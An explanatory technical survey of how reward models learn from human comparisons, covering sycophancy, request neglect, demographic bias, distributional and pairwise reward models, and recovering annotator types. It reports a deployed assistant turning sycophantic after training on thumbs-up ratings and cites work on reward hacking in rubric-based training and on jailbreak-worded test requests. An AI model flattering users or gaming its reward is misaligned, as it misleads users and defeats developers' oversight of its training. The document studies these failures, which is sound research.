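This account makes it plausible that biased human judgments affected a deployed assistant, but it doesn't show that a wrong choice model was the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no test that removed only the ratings. A thumbs-up also rates one answer rather than comparing answers, and OpenAI doesn't say what formula it used to turn the ratings into a reward.

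The weighting alone could have made the combined reward favor agreeing answers. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, while user ratings put the agreeing answer 1.5 points ahead. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the correction leads by 0.5. With equal weights, the agreeing answer leads by 0.25. The signals are the same in both cases, so a better model of how users rate answers would not change the result.

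Users may also have reported their immediate reactions accurately. In that case, the mistake was to treat short-term satisfaction as a measure of what was good for them, much as in the shopping experiment with ratings given before the outcome. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who asked the question, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes sycophancy worse. Only some users rate answers, and their preferences may differ from those of users who don't. To separate the effects of these factors, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with one of them changed at a time.

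OpenAI's checks didn't catch the problem. The company says that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. A test shaped by the same preference as the training signal can't show that the preference is a poor guide.

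### Scores that neglect the request

A reward model can also go wrong when annotators have judged well. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, study training pairs in which an answer's quality depends only weakly on the request. If one answer is fluent and the other garbled, for instance, a reward model can learn to pick the right one without using the request. Liu and colleagues find that such pairs encourage the model to neglect the request and make its scores less accurate. Dou, Chen and colleagues, in *Lost in the Context*, report the related finding that reward models often give the context only a small share of their attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight parts of its input.

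The request then becomes a kind of hidden context, even though the reward model receives it. Unlike an annotator's identity, the request is in the data, so changing the training can recover it.

DARM adds a term to the training objective that rewards mutual information between the request and the score for a given answer, so that knowing the request helps predict the score. Suppose the answer is "Paris" and the request is equally likely to ask for the capital of France or of Spain. The mutual information is zero if "Paris" always gets the same score, and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if it gets a different score for each request. It would also be $\ln 2$ if "Paris" scored higher as the capital of Spain, so human comparisons are still needed to train the model to give the correct answer the higher score.

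The abstract of *DARM* reports more accurate and consistent scores than strong baselines, on familiar and unfamiliar data, and better-aligned assistants after RLHF, but it doesn't give the size of these gains. An older remedy, *RRM* (2024), adds training pairs that use answers borrowed from other requests, so that superficial features are balanced between chosen and rejected answers. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 80.61% to 84.15%. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits each score into a part that depends on the request and a part that doesn't, and uses the second part to decide which training pairs to prioritise.

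None of these methods targets sycophancy, and DARM could conceivably make it worse. A sycophantic reward model's scores depend heavily on the request, because the model scores an answer higher when it matches the belief stated there.

### Whose opinions the scores match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with US opinion surveys covering 60 demographic groups and 493 questions. Each reward model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into percentages with the exponential formula used in the Bradley-Terry model. A match of 1 means these percentages are identical to a group's survey answers.

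How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, agreement with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But in the US surveys, the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

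The scale of the scores complicates this result. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged but makes the percentages more extreme. A reward model with small score gaps produces nearly equal percentages, so it closely matches any evenly divided group. With two options, an even split matches a 50–50 group perfectly but a 90–10 group at only 0.6, whichever option the 90–10 group prefers. Small score gaps could therefore explain part of the consistent order, including Elle's finding that groups with more extreme political ideologies were among the worst matched. People may also hold an opinion without wanting an assistant to endorse it.

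Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) avoid both difficulties in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* by using people's own ratings of answers. They checked how often nine reward models ranked pairs of answers in the same order as PRISM participants did. Agreement differed by 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points between the best- and worst-matched religious groups, depending on the reward model. The gaps between genders were at most 5.6 points.

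The gap between the best and worst of many groups is partly due to chance, especially when some groups are small. One reward model's 10.1-point gap between religions, for example, wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22). Participants also wrote their own requests, so a group may agree less with a reward model because its members asked harder questions or rated answers less consistently. The audit shows that reward models predict some groups' choices better than others', but it doesn't show that averaging over those groups in training caused the difference.

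Some biases may predate preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open reward models and found that their values differed depending on the language model they were built on. Those built on Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion. Better data about annotators wouldn't necessarily remove a preference that the reward model had before it saw any comparisons.

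### What current training uses besides human comparisons

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it trains ChatGPT's models on rewards from a variety of sources, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with its Model Spec, a document setting out how its models should behave. The company doesn't publish how it weights these signals or say which of them rely on paid annotators, so it's unclear how much of the total reward comes from human comparisons.

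Two papers from 2026 use written criteria to score answers. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, an AI judge receives a question, an answer and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met, partly met or not met. The judge is told to ignore length and style unless the criterion mentions them. A separate judging step gives the whole answer a numerical score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the assistant sees only the user's request during training, while the verifier that scores its answer also sees the criteria. These research methods don't show how widely companies use such criteria.

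Each alternative removes some of the errors described so far and keeps others:

| Source of the reward | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks, such as software tests | Annotators' biases and the choice model | Errors in whatever the check leaves out |
| Written criteria marked by an AI judge | The need to infer every value from choices | One set of priorities for people who disagree; the judge's biases |
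| Comparisons made by an AI judge | Annotators' fatigue and carelessness | The choice model; a bias repeated across the whole dataset |

Automatic checks separate rewards from human preferences most clearly. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward based on correctness still favours agreement with a false belief, the fault lies in the check, not in anyone's preferences. But such checks can't settle questions of taste and priority.

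Written criteria could solve the college-aid problem, because a developer could require answers to mention the grants. But the developer would first have to think of the low-income students, and then decide how much their need should weigh against everyone else's convenience.

AI judges may reintroduce errors that developers hoped to avoid. A judge trained on human comparisons can learn the annotators' preference for agreement or confident prose, and one that sees only an agent's summary can miss hidden failures just as a person can. Shapira and colleagues argue that their results support non-human feedback, but their amplification condition applies to any score, including one from an AI judge.

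## Tests of reward models that output a range of scores

A distributional reward model is still trained on human comparisons, but it gives each answer a range of possible scores, with a probability for each. An answer that everyone finds acceptable can then look different from one that half the annotators love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this approach, which they call distributional preference learning, to detect hidden context.

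### Two ways to represent the range

The mean-and-variance form gives each answer a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The reward model predicts how likely a score drawn from A's distribution is to exceed one drawn from B's. When an annotator prefers A, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

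Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap between the means is 0.5 and the denominator is 1.58, so the model predicts that A wins 62% of the time. The loss is 0.47 if the annotator prefers A and 0.98 if the annotator prefers B. If A's standard deviation were also 0.5, the prediction would rise to 76%, and the loss if the annotator prefers B would rise to 1.43. Training therefore widens the score ranges of answers that often lose to answers with lower means.

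The categorical form gives each answer a probability for every score in a fixed, evenly spaced list. To predict the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, it adds the probability that A's score is higher to half the probability of a tie.

This form can represent two separate groups of people, which a normal distribution can't. In the college-aid example, 20% of users value the grant information at +10 and the rest value it at −1. A normal distribution with the correct mean (1.2) and standard deviation (4.4) puts 31% of users below −1, although no user values the information that low.

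### Disagreement, or too little data

The range should show how much an answer's value varies with hidden context. This variation differs from uncertainty about the average value, which shrinks with more data. If the company could measure utilities directly, a survey of 100 users would estimate the average value of the grant information with a standard error of 0.44, and a survey of 10,000 would reduce this to 0.044. The standard deviation across users would be 4.4 in both surveys.

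*Z-Reward* (2026), which scores images generated from text, predicts a probability for each grade in a scoring guide. The paper treats these probabilities as the model's own uncertainty between neighbouring grades. It doesn't claim that they match how annotators' scores varied for each image, so a developer would be wrong to read them as disagreement among annotators.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt the $r^2$ statistic from regression:

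$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the answers' mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores}+\text{average variance within an answer's range}}.$$

If the mean scores have a variance of 4 and the scores within each answer's range have an average variance of 1, $r^2$ is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The method attributes the remaining 0.2 of the variation to hidden context. This share also depends on which answers are in the dataset. Adding terrible answers that everyone rejects would raise $r^2$ without changing anyone's opinion of the others.

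### Tests with a known source of hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on invented options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at its number. Half the population valued each option from 0.8 upwards at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero, so its average value was still its number. Ordinary training closely followed Borda count, as their theorem predicts. Borda count ranks option 0.5, with an average win rate of 60%, above option 1, with 55%, although option 1 is worth twice as much on average. The distributional models correctly gave wide ranges to the options above 0.8.

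The larger test used HH-RLHF. In half of its comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, leaving out which goal applied to each comparison:

| Training comparisons | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
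| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Merging the two goals lowered $r^2$ in both forms, so the method detected a source of hidden context that the researchers knew was there. The absolute values are much less informative, because the same helpfulness data give 0.89 or 0.63 depending on the form. The value of 0.53 therefore doesn't show that hidden context causes 47% of the variation in people's judgments.

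The researchers then tested whether the ranges could make a reward model safer. They used requests worded to get around a chatbot's safety training, each paired with one safe and one unsafe answer. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary request was more helpful:

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Scored the unsafe answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
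|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the researchers ranked answers by their means, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary model trained on the same data. The improvement came entirely from ranking answers by the 0.01 quantile, the score that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. In the numerical example above, A has the higher mean, but its 0.01 quantile is −2.49, compared with −0.66 for B. Unsafe answers tend to please annotators who judge helpfulness and displease those who judge harmlessness, so their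 range of scores is wide and ranking by the 0.01 quantile penalises them.

Using the low quantile reduced the mean-and-variance model's accuracy on helpfulness by two points. It did not reduce the categorical model's accuracy, which was already two points below the ordinary model's. If developers know which goal each comparison used, they can instead train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide explicitly how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend the low quantile when nobody recorded the goal, for instance because annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

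Low-quantile scoring is also a value judgment, because it lets a small group who dislike an answer nearly veto it. The true 0.01 quantile is −1 for including the grant information and 0 for leaving it out, so a cautious reward model would favor leaving it out, just as the ordinary one does. The normal distribution exaggerates the problem by putting the quantile at −9.0, far below the value any user assigns.

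### What anonymous pairs reveal about spread

The mean-and-variance loss depends only on the gap between two means divided by their combined spread. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all predictions unchanged, so the data can at most determine their relative sizes. A single win rate is also consistent with infinitely many combinations of gap and spread.

Win rates can determine the spread of each answer's scores only if there are at least four answers to the same request, even when the scores are normally distributed and annotators compare every pair many times. Three answers provide three win rates, but their means and standard deviations leave four unknowns once we fix the zero point and the scale. Four answers provide six win rates for six unknowns. MultiPref has only two answers per request, so a network trained on it has to infer spread from patterns across different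 requests.

The loss also treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, even though the same person judges both answers. Suppose answers A and B each have a standard deviation of 2 across people, A is better by 0.5 on average, and people who like one also tend to like the other, with a correlation of 0.9. A then wins 71% of comparisons. If the scores were independent, A would win only 57%. To reproduce the 71% with the same gap, the model has to shrink both standard deviations to 0.63, less than a third of their true size, so it will underestimate disagreement about answers that resemble each other.

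Even a correct range of scores wouldn't distinguish the careless crowd from the split crowd, because their anonymous comparisons look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when their method recovers the true distribution of utilities.

### Finding pairs that divide annotators

Labels from several people for the same pair provide more information, especially if they record how strongly each person feels. Zhang and colleagues, who audited disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, used these labels to train a different kind of mean-and-variance model. They treat a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted share of each label to its share among the annotators.

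The cut-offs fix the scale, and they can distinguish populations that the original loss can't. Suppose the difference in people's scores for A and B has a mean and standard deviation of 1 in one population, and a mean and standard deviation of 3 in another. In both, 84% of people score A higher, but 0.6% of the first population significantly prefer B, compared with 6.7% of the second.

Zhang and colleagues also stop assuming during training that the two scores are independent. They set the correlation between the scores in proportion to the share of annotators who declared a tie, reasoning that people give similar scores to similar answers. For HelpSteer2, they train another model to predict the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5.

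Each model was tested on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. The tests measured how often the model agreed with annotators about the better answer, and how well it separated pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. The second measure was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. For the ordinary models, a small gap between the two answers' scores counted as a sign of disagreement.

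| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

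The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing at finding divisive pairs, even when trained on every annotator's label. A small score gap is therefore a poor sign of disagreement. In a related test, a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the majority's choice higher by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly disagreed.

The distributional models did better, but their signal is still weak. With an AUROC of 0.615, a divisive pair looks less divisive than an agreed one nearly two times in five. A developer who used this model to remove divisive pairs would also discard many agreed ones.

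With the original loss, the reward model was barely better than guessing at picking the preferred answer in MultiPref, although the same loss had matched the ordinary model on HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF has many more comparisons, so the method may need more data than MultiPref provides. Comparing the original loss with the new one also doesn't show how much the assumption of independence matters, because the two differ in how they use ties and strengths of preference.

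### Later distributional models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* that all the usual output formats are too restrictive. A normal distribution has only one peak, a categorical distribution can only use scores from a fixed list, and models that predict a fixed set of quantiles can put them in the wrong order. Their reward model instead generates scores the way image generators produce pictures. It starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps, guided by a language model's representation of the request and answer. They repeat this 32 times to get 32 possible scores.

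They tested whether these scores match real disagreement, using HelpSteer2's several ratings of each answer. On a scale from 0 to 4, the predicted helpfulness scores would have to move by 0.80 points on average to match the annotators' ratings. A baseline that predicts the dataset's overall spread of ratings for every answer was off by 1.03. For correctness, the figures were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline was closer on the researchers' other two measures of distance.

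The predicted scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of the answers whose ratings were at most one point apart. Some of the clusters in the second group could be real, since three to five annotators can miss a minority view, but the model often predicts a split where the data show none. The baselines didn't include the normal and quantile reward models that Wang and colleagues criticise, so the test doesn't show that those models represent disagreement less well.

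Cautious scoring helped much less here than on HH-RLHF. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean score before choosing the best of several answers, accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. This penalty is much milder than using the 0.01 quantile, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean in a normal distribution. The tests also weren't designed around two conflicting goals, so they measured something different from the HH-RLHF test.

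The ranges were more useful for deciding when not to trust the reward model. Leaving out the 30% most uncertain decisions raised accuracy by 4.6 to 7.3 points on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, and by an average of 2.8 points on tasks with objectively correct answers. An ordinary reward model can also abstain when two scores are close, so part of this gain may not require a range.

The model tested against human ratings was trained on 569,000 examples with explicit ratings. A second version was trained only on pairs. Since pairs contain no ratings, the researchers invented targets of +0.5 for the preferred answer and −0.5 for the rejected one, whether the preference was mild or strong. An answer that wins three quarters of its comparisons therefore gets a target of +0.5 three quarters of the time and −0.5 otherwise, regardless of how much the people who judged it valued it. The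 second version was nearly as accurate on standard benchmarks (65.8% compared with 66.2%), but those benchmarks only test which answer gets the higher score, so they can't validate the ranges it outputs.

### Can language models predict disagreement?

Collecting several labels for every pair is expensive, so developers might ask a language model to predict where people would disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. They gave each model the annotation guidelines and asked what share of annotators would choose each label, then compared the predicted variance with the variance in the annotators' actual labels.

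On 1,000 random pairs from HelpSteer2, the best correlation between predicted and measured disagreement was 0.23, so the predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation. Only a handful of people judged each pair, which makes the measured disagreement noisy, so even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1. The models did better on hate speech, where the best correlation was 0.46.

Asking conventional chat models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions. Models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did worse than the chat models on items that strongly divided people, beating them in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. In a small sample, the explanations from these models mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while those from the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account.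 The test used DeepSeek-R1 and other models of its generation, and newer models may do better.

Ni and colleagues also trained two small models on human labels. On the HelpSteer2 pairs that most divided people, these models' predicted shares were off by 9 to 11 percentage points, compared with 18 for the best language model. On these pairs, the minority always made up between a third and a half of the annotators. Answering "50%" every time would therefore never be off by more than 17 points, so it would have beaten every language model. The small models may have learned little more than a constant guess like this, since their predictions had almost no correlation with disagreement on the random pairs (0.003 and 0.020). On hate speech, one of them reached a correlation of 0.55, higher than any language model.

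A language model that acts as a judge doesn't usually receive a question about disagreement, only a request to compare two answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how often such a judge declared a winner:

| Annotators' view of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most declared a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| They disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
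| They strongly disagreed | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was about as decisive when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. For unclear requests, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification 6.9. An assistant whose developers had deliberately designed it to refuse or ask for clarification in such cases would therefore lose points in evaluations.

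Zhang and colleagues suggest removing such cases from general benchmarks. They used their HelpSteer2 model, which predicts rating shares, to find them in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. Of the 50 requests the model marked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were unclear. So a model with a modest AUROC can be good enough to pick candidates for a person to check.

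### Models that predict each comparison directly

A distributional model still describes each answer separately. In the mean-and-variance form, when two answers are compared, the one with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so the model can't represent a preference cycle. Some researchers therefore predict the result of each comparison directly.

Earlier models of this kind read both answers together. For 64 candidate answers, that means 2,016 separate comparisons, and swapping the order of the two answers can change the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each answer a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, answer $i$ has two numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

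$$s(i,j)=x_i y_j-y_i x_j.$$

Swapping the answers only reverses the sign. If every answer has the same $y$, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, with $x$ as the score. If we place three answers evenly around a circle of radius 1.13, each beats the next 75% of the time, and the last beats the first at the same rate. With enough numbers per answer, the model can reproduce any set of win rates strictly between 0% and 100%, including those of the population from the first section, where A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time while A and C tie.

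*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that its model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. Its model was also more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench. Because the researchers constructed the cycles from an existing dataset, the cyclic test shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that annotators have them. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites reports of cyclic human choices in experiments going back to 1969, but no one has measured how often annotators have lasting cyclic preferences about assistants' answers.

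*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a part that forms a cycle. In the population just mentioned, the log-odds are 1.10 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C, and 0 for C over A. Their average, 0.73, is one simple measure of the cyclic part. Subtracting it from each leaves a consistent ranking, with A 0.37 above B and B 0.37 above C.

Without a single score per answer, developers need another rule for training the assistant. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples a group of answers to each request, compares them on several learned dimensions, and adjusts the weights of those dimensions during training to discourage the assistant from exploiting the reward.

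The rule for choosing an answer matters as much as the preference model. If developers reward an answer for its average win rate against a fixed set of other answers, they are again using Borda count. In the earlier 60/40 example, this rule still picks B, while Nash learning picks A because A beats each of the others 60% of the time.

Both rules leave out the grant information that low-income students need, because a pairwise model defines a preference as the average of the annotators' choices, and that average doesn't reflect how much the information is worth to those students.

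## Recovering who was judging: the data required and the methods tested

An annotator type is an unrecorded group of annotators who share the same values. If developers knew the types, they could estimate each group's values separately and then decide how to weigh them. Developers can't identify the types from anonymous choices between two answers, however many they collect, but they sometimes can with slightly richer data.

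### Two populations with identical win rates

In population X, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In population Y, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Everyone chooses according to their ranking.

| | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to B and also B to C | 50% | 0% |
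| Pick as the best of the three | A 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% |

Everyone's second choice is B in population X and A in population Y. If a first choice is worth 1 to each person, a second choice 0.6 and a last choice 0, the answer with the highest average value is B in X and A in Y. But a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score in both populations.

A developer can tell the populations apart by linking two choices made by the same person, one between A and B and one between B and C. In X, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in Y nobody has both preferences. The test still works if people make independent errors in 12% of comparisons, since the two choices then follow the order A, B, C or its reverse 79% of the time in X and 21% in Y. But the developer has to link the right comparisons. Linking A versus C with B versus C gives the same results in both populations,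 because everyone ranks C either first or last.

A single question also works if it offers all three answers, because nobody in X picks B as best and nobody in Y picks A.

An even split can also occur when annotators see no difference between two answers but have to choose one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether recorded disagreement reflects lasting differences, ties hidden by the forced choice, or both. Letting annotators declare a tie would help separate these cases.

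### Why three options reveal more than two

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies the same problem for people who make Bradley-Terry errors. In its model, each answer has features, such as relevance and style, and each person places a weight on every feature. An answer's value to a person is the weighted sum of its features. The developer wants to know how the weights are distributed across the population.

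Choices between two answers can't determine this distribution. If half the population holds one set of weights and the other half holds the opposite, every answer wins half its comparisons, whatever the weights are. In general, these choices show only how many more people hold a set of weights than hold its opposite. A population split 60–40 between opposites therefore produces the same win rates as one in which 20% hold the majority's weights and 80% are indifferent.

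Offering people a third option makes it possible to tell these explanations apart. Suppose three answers are worth 2, 0 and −2 to half the population, and −2, 0 and 2 to the other half. People then pick the middle answer as the best 12% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, they would pick it 33% of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate an econometrics theorem by Jeremy Fox and others that, given unlimited people, one choice per person among three or more options determines the whole distribution. The theorem requires that the features vary enough, including among answers that barely differ, that very large weights are rare, and that the options people see are unrelated to their values. The last condition is doubtful for datasets such as PRISM, in which people wrote their own requests and so influenced the answers they saw.

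A developer who knows the distribution still needs many choices from the same person to tell which type that person belongs to. Those choices must include at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features. A reward model may use thousands of features, and most annotators make far fewer comparisons than that.

### Sorting annotators into types

Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, a method that needs less data because it assumes a small number of annotator types. It adapts expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. The developer starts with one copy of the assistant for each type. In the first step, the method calculates how well each copy predicts an annotator's choices and converts the results into probabilities that the annotator belongs to each type. In the second step, it retrains every copy on all the data, weighting each annotator's choices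 by the probability that the annotator belongs to that copy's type. It then repeats both steps.

Suppose two types are equally common, and an annotator has made three choices. The first copy gave each choice a probability of 0.8, and the second gave each 0.4. The likelihoods of all three choices together are 0.512 and 0.064, so the probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 89%. After a single choice, it would have been 67%.

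In their 2025 preprint, Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators. The test most relevant to the theorem used three personalities, with the second the exact opposite of the first. Each simulated person made one choice, from either two or three phrases. For each personality, the researchers reported the accuracy of whichever trained copy suited it best:

| Training method | First personality (30% of people) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) | Weighted average |
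|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

Sorting people into types brought no overall gain when they chose between two options. With three options, it improved results for both opposed personalities, but accuracy was still 14 points below that of models trained with the types known. Some of the gain may come from extra information, because picking one phrase out of three gives two comparisons instead of one.

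The other test used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each simulated person answered 32 questions, so the method had many choices from the same person to work with. Compared with one model for everyone, EM-DPO raised accuracy by 2.9 points for Britain and 1.3 for Pakistan, but lowered it by 1.7 for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico. The paper emphasises larger gains in the reward margin, but rescaling the scores can enlarge every margin without improving how any pair is ranked.

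### How much annotator information the average requires

Some developers need only the average value of each answer across annotator types. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask how much developers would have to know about annotators to learn that average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to identify the option with the higher average value when people never make mistakes. Shirali and colleagues prove that the same holds when people make Bradley-Terry errors. In the earlier example, 70% of people valued an option at 1 and 30% at −4, and it won 51.7% of comparisons despite an average value of −0.5. If everyone valued the option at 0.07, it would have the same win rate, but it would be the better option on average.

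The proof allows an answer to have any value for each type. If values are weighted sums of features, a developer could get around the proof by comparing answers that barely differ, because the Bradley-Terry curve is almost straight near a gap of zero. When every value in the example is cut to a tenth, the option wins 48.8% of comparisons, which correctly ranks it below the alternative. But measuring rates so close to 50% takes a lot of data, and the method depends on people's errors following the formula even when they can hardly tell the answers apart.

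The least annotator information that Shirali and colleagues find useful is knowing that two choices came from the same person. From many such pairs, a model can learn how often one person would make the same choice both times if asked the same question twice. This measures how much preferences vary between people, which ordinary training ignores, and Shirali and colleagues use it to correct the DPO loss. The data don't need to include repeated questions, because the model can generalise from pairs of choices on different questions.

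In a small synthetic test with three types, ordinary DPO favoured the answers that the middle type liked best, although answers close to what the other two types wanted had a higher average value. The corrected version moved towards the higher-value answers, and a stronger correction moved it further. The correction is approximate because it accounts for the spread of preferences but not their skew. In the 70/30 example, the solution nearest to the ordinary estimate changes the estimated gap from 0.07 to 0.12, which is further from the true average of −0.5.

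The average preference can be recovered exactly if a representative of every type labels every pair and only the unanimous verdicts are kept. Suppose A is better than B by 2 for one type and worse by 1 for another, an average of 0.5 in A's favor. Both representatives choose A 23.7% of the time and both choose B 8.7% of the time. The odds of a unanimous verdict favoring A are therefore $e$ to 1, and the logarithm of the odds, divided by the number of types, is exactly 0.5.

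Discarding disagreements wastes most of the data, since the two representatives disagree 68% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that reliably finds the best policy by training the assistant directly on these labels must discard every disagreement. To use all the labels, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

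The researchers tested the unanimous-verdict method on HH-RLHF with three simulated types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average order rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the method drew new choices from all three types for every pair until they agreed, while ordinary training used one choice per pair. The comparison therefore shows what complete information can achieve, but it doesn't measure what a developer would gain from the same annotation budget.

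### What response time adds

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover people's average preference from anonymous choices by also using how long each choice took. People tend to decide faster when they care more, so response time can indicate how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain quick decisions. In this model, evidence builds up at random, with an average drift $v$ towards the better option. The person chooses when the total reaches $b$ or $-b$. The drift is the difference in value between the options, and a more cautious person has a larger $b$. The probability of choosing the first option and the average response time are

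$$P=\sigma(2bv),\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

If we ignore the time, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose the college-aid information is worth 3 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −0.5 to everyone else, so its average value is 0.2. With $b=1$, the answer that includes it wins only 41% of comparisons, and ordinary training scores that answer below the one that omits it. But low-income users decide in 0.33 units of time on average, and the others in 0.92. The estimator weights each choice according to its response time, giving the fastest choices the most weight. Echenique and colleagues prove that the average of the weighted choices converges to the average value, even if each person makes only one choice. Under their assumptions, distortion falls to 1 with unlimited data.

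The main assumption is that everyone has the same $b$. If that is false, a naturally cautious annotator would look like someone with weaker preferences. Echenique and colleagues estimate the shared $b$ from the response times, but the estimate depends heavily on the fastest responses, which are also the most likely to be accidental. With $b=1$, a choice made after 0.05 units of time counts about 19 times as much as one made after 0.5, so an annotator who clicks without reading could have a large influence.

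They tested the method on 98 people who repeatedly chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. To define the correct answer, they fitted each person's choices separately and averaged the results. The method then estimated this average from up to 5,000 anonymous choices. Its estimate was about 3.6° away from the correct direction, compared with about 6.5° for Bradley-Terry. Both errors are small, and there were only two features, amount and delay.

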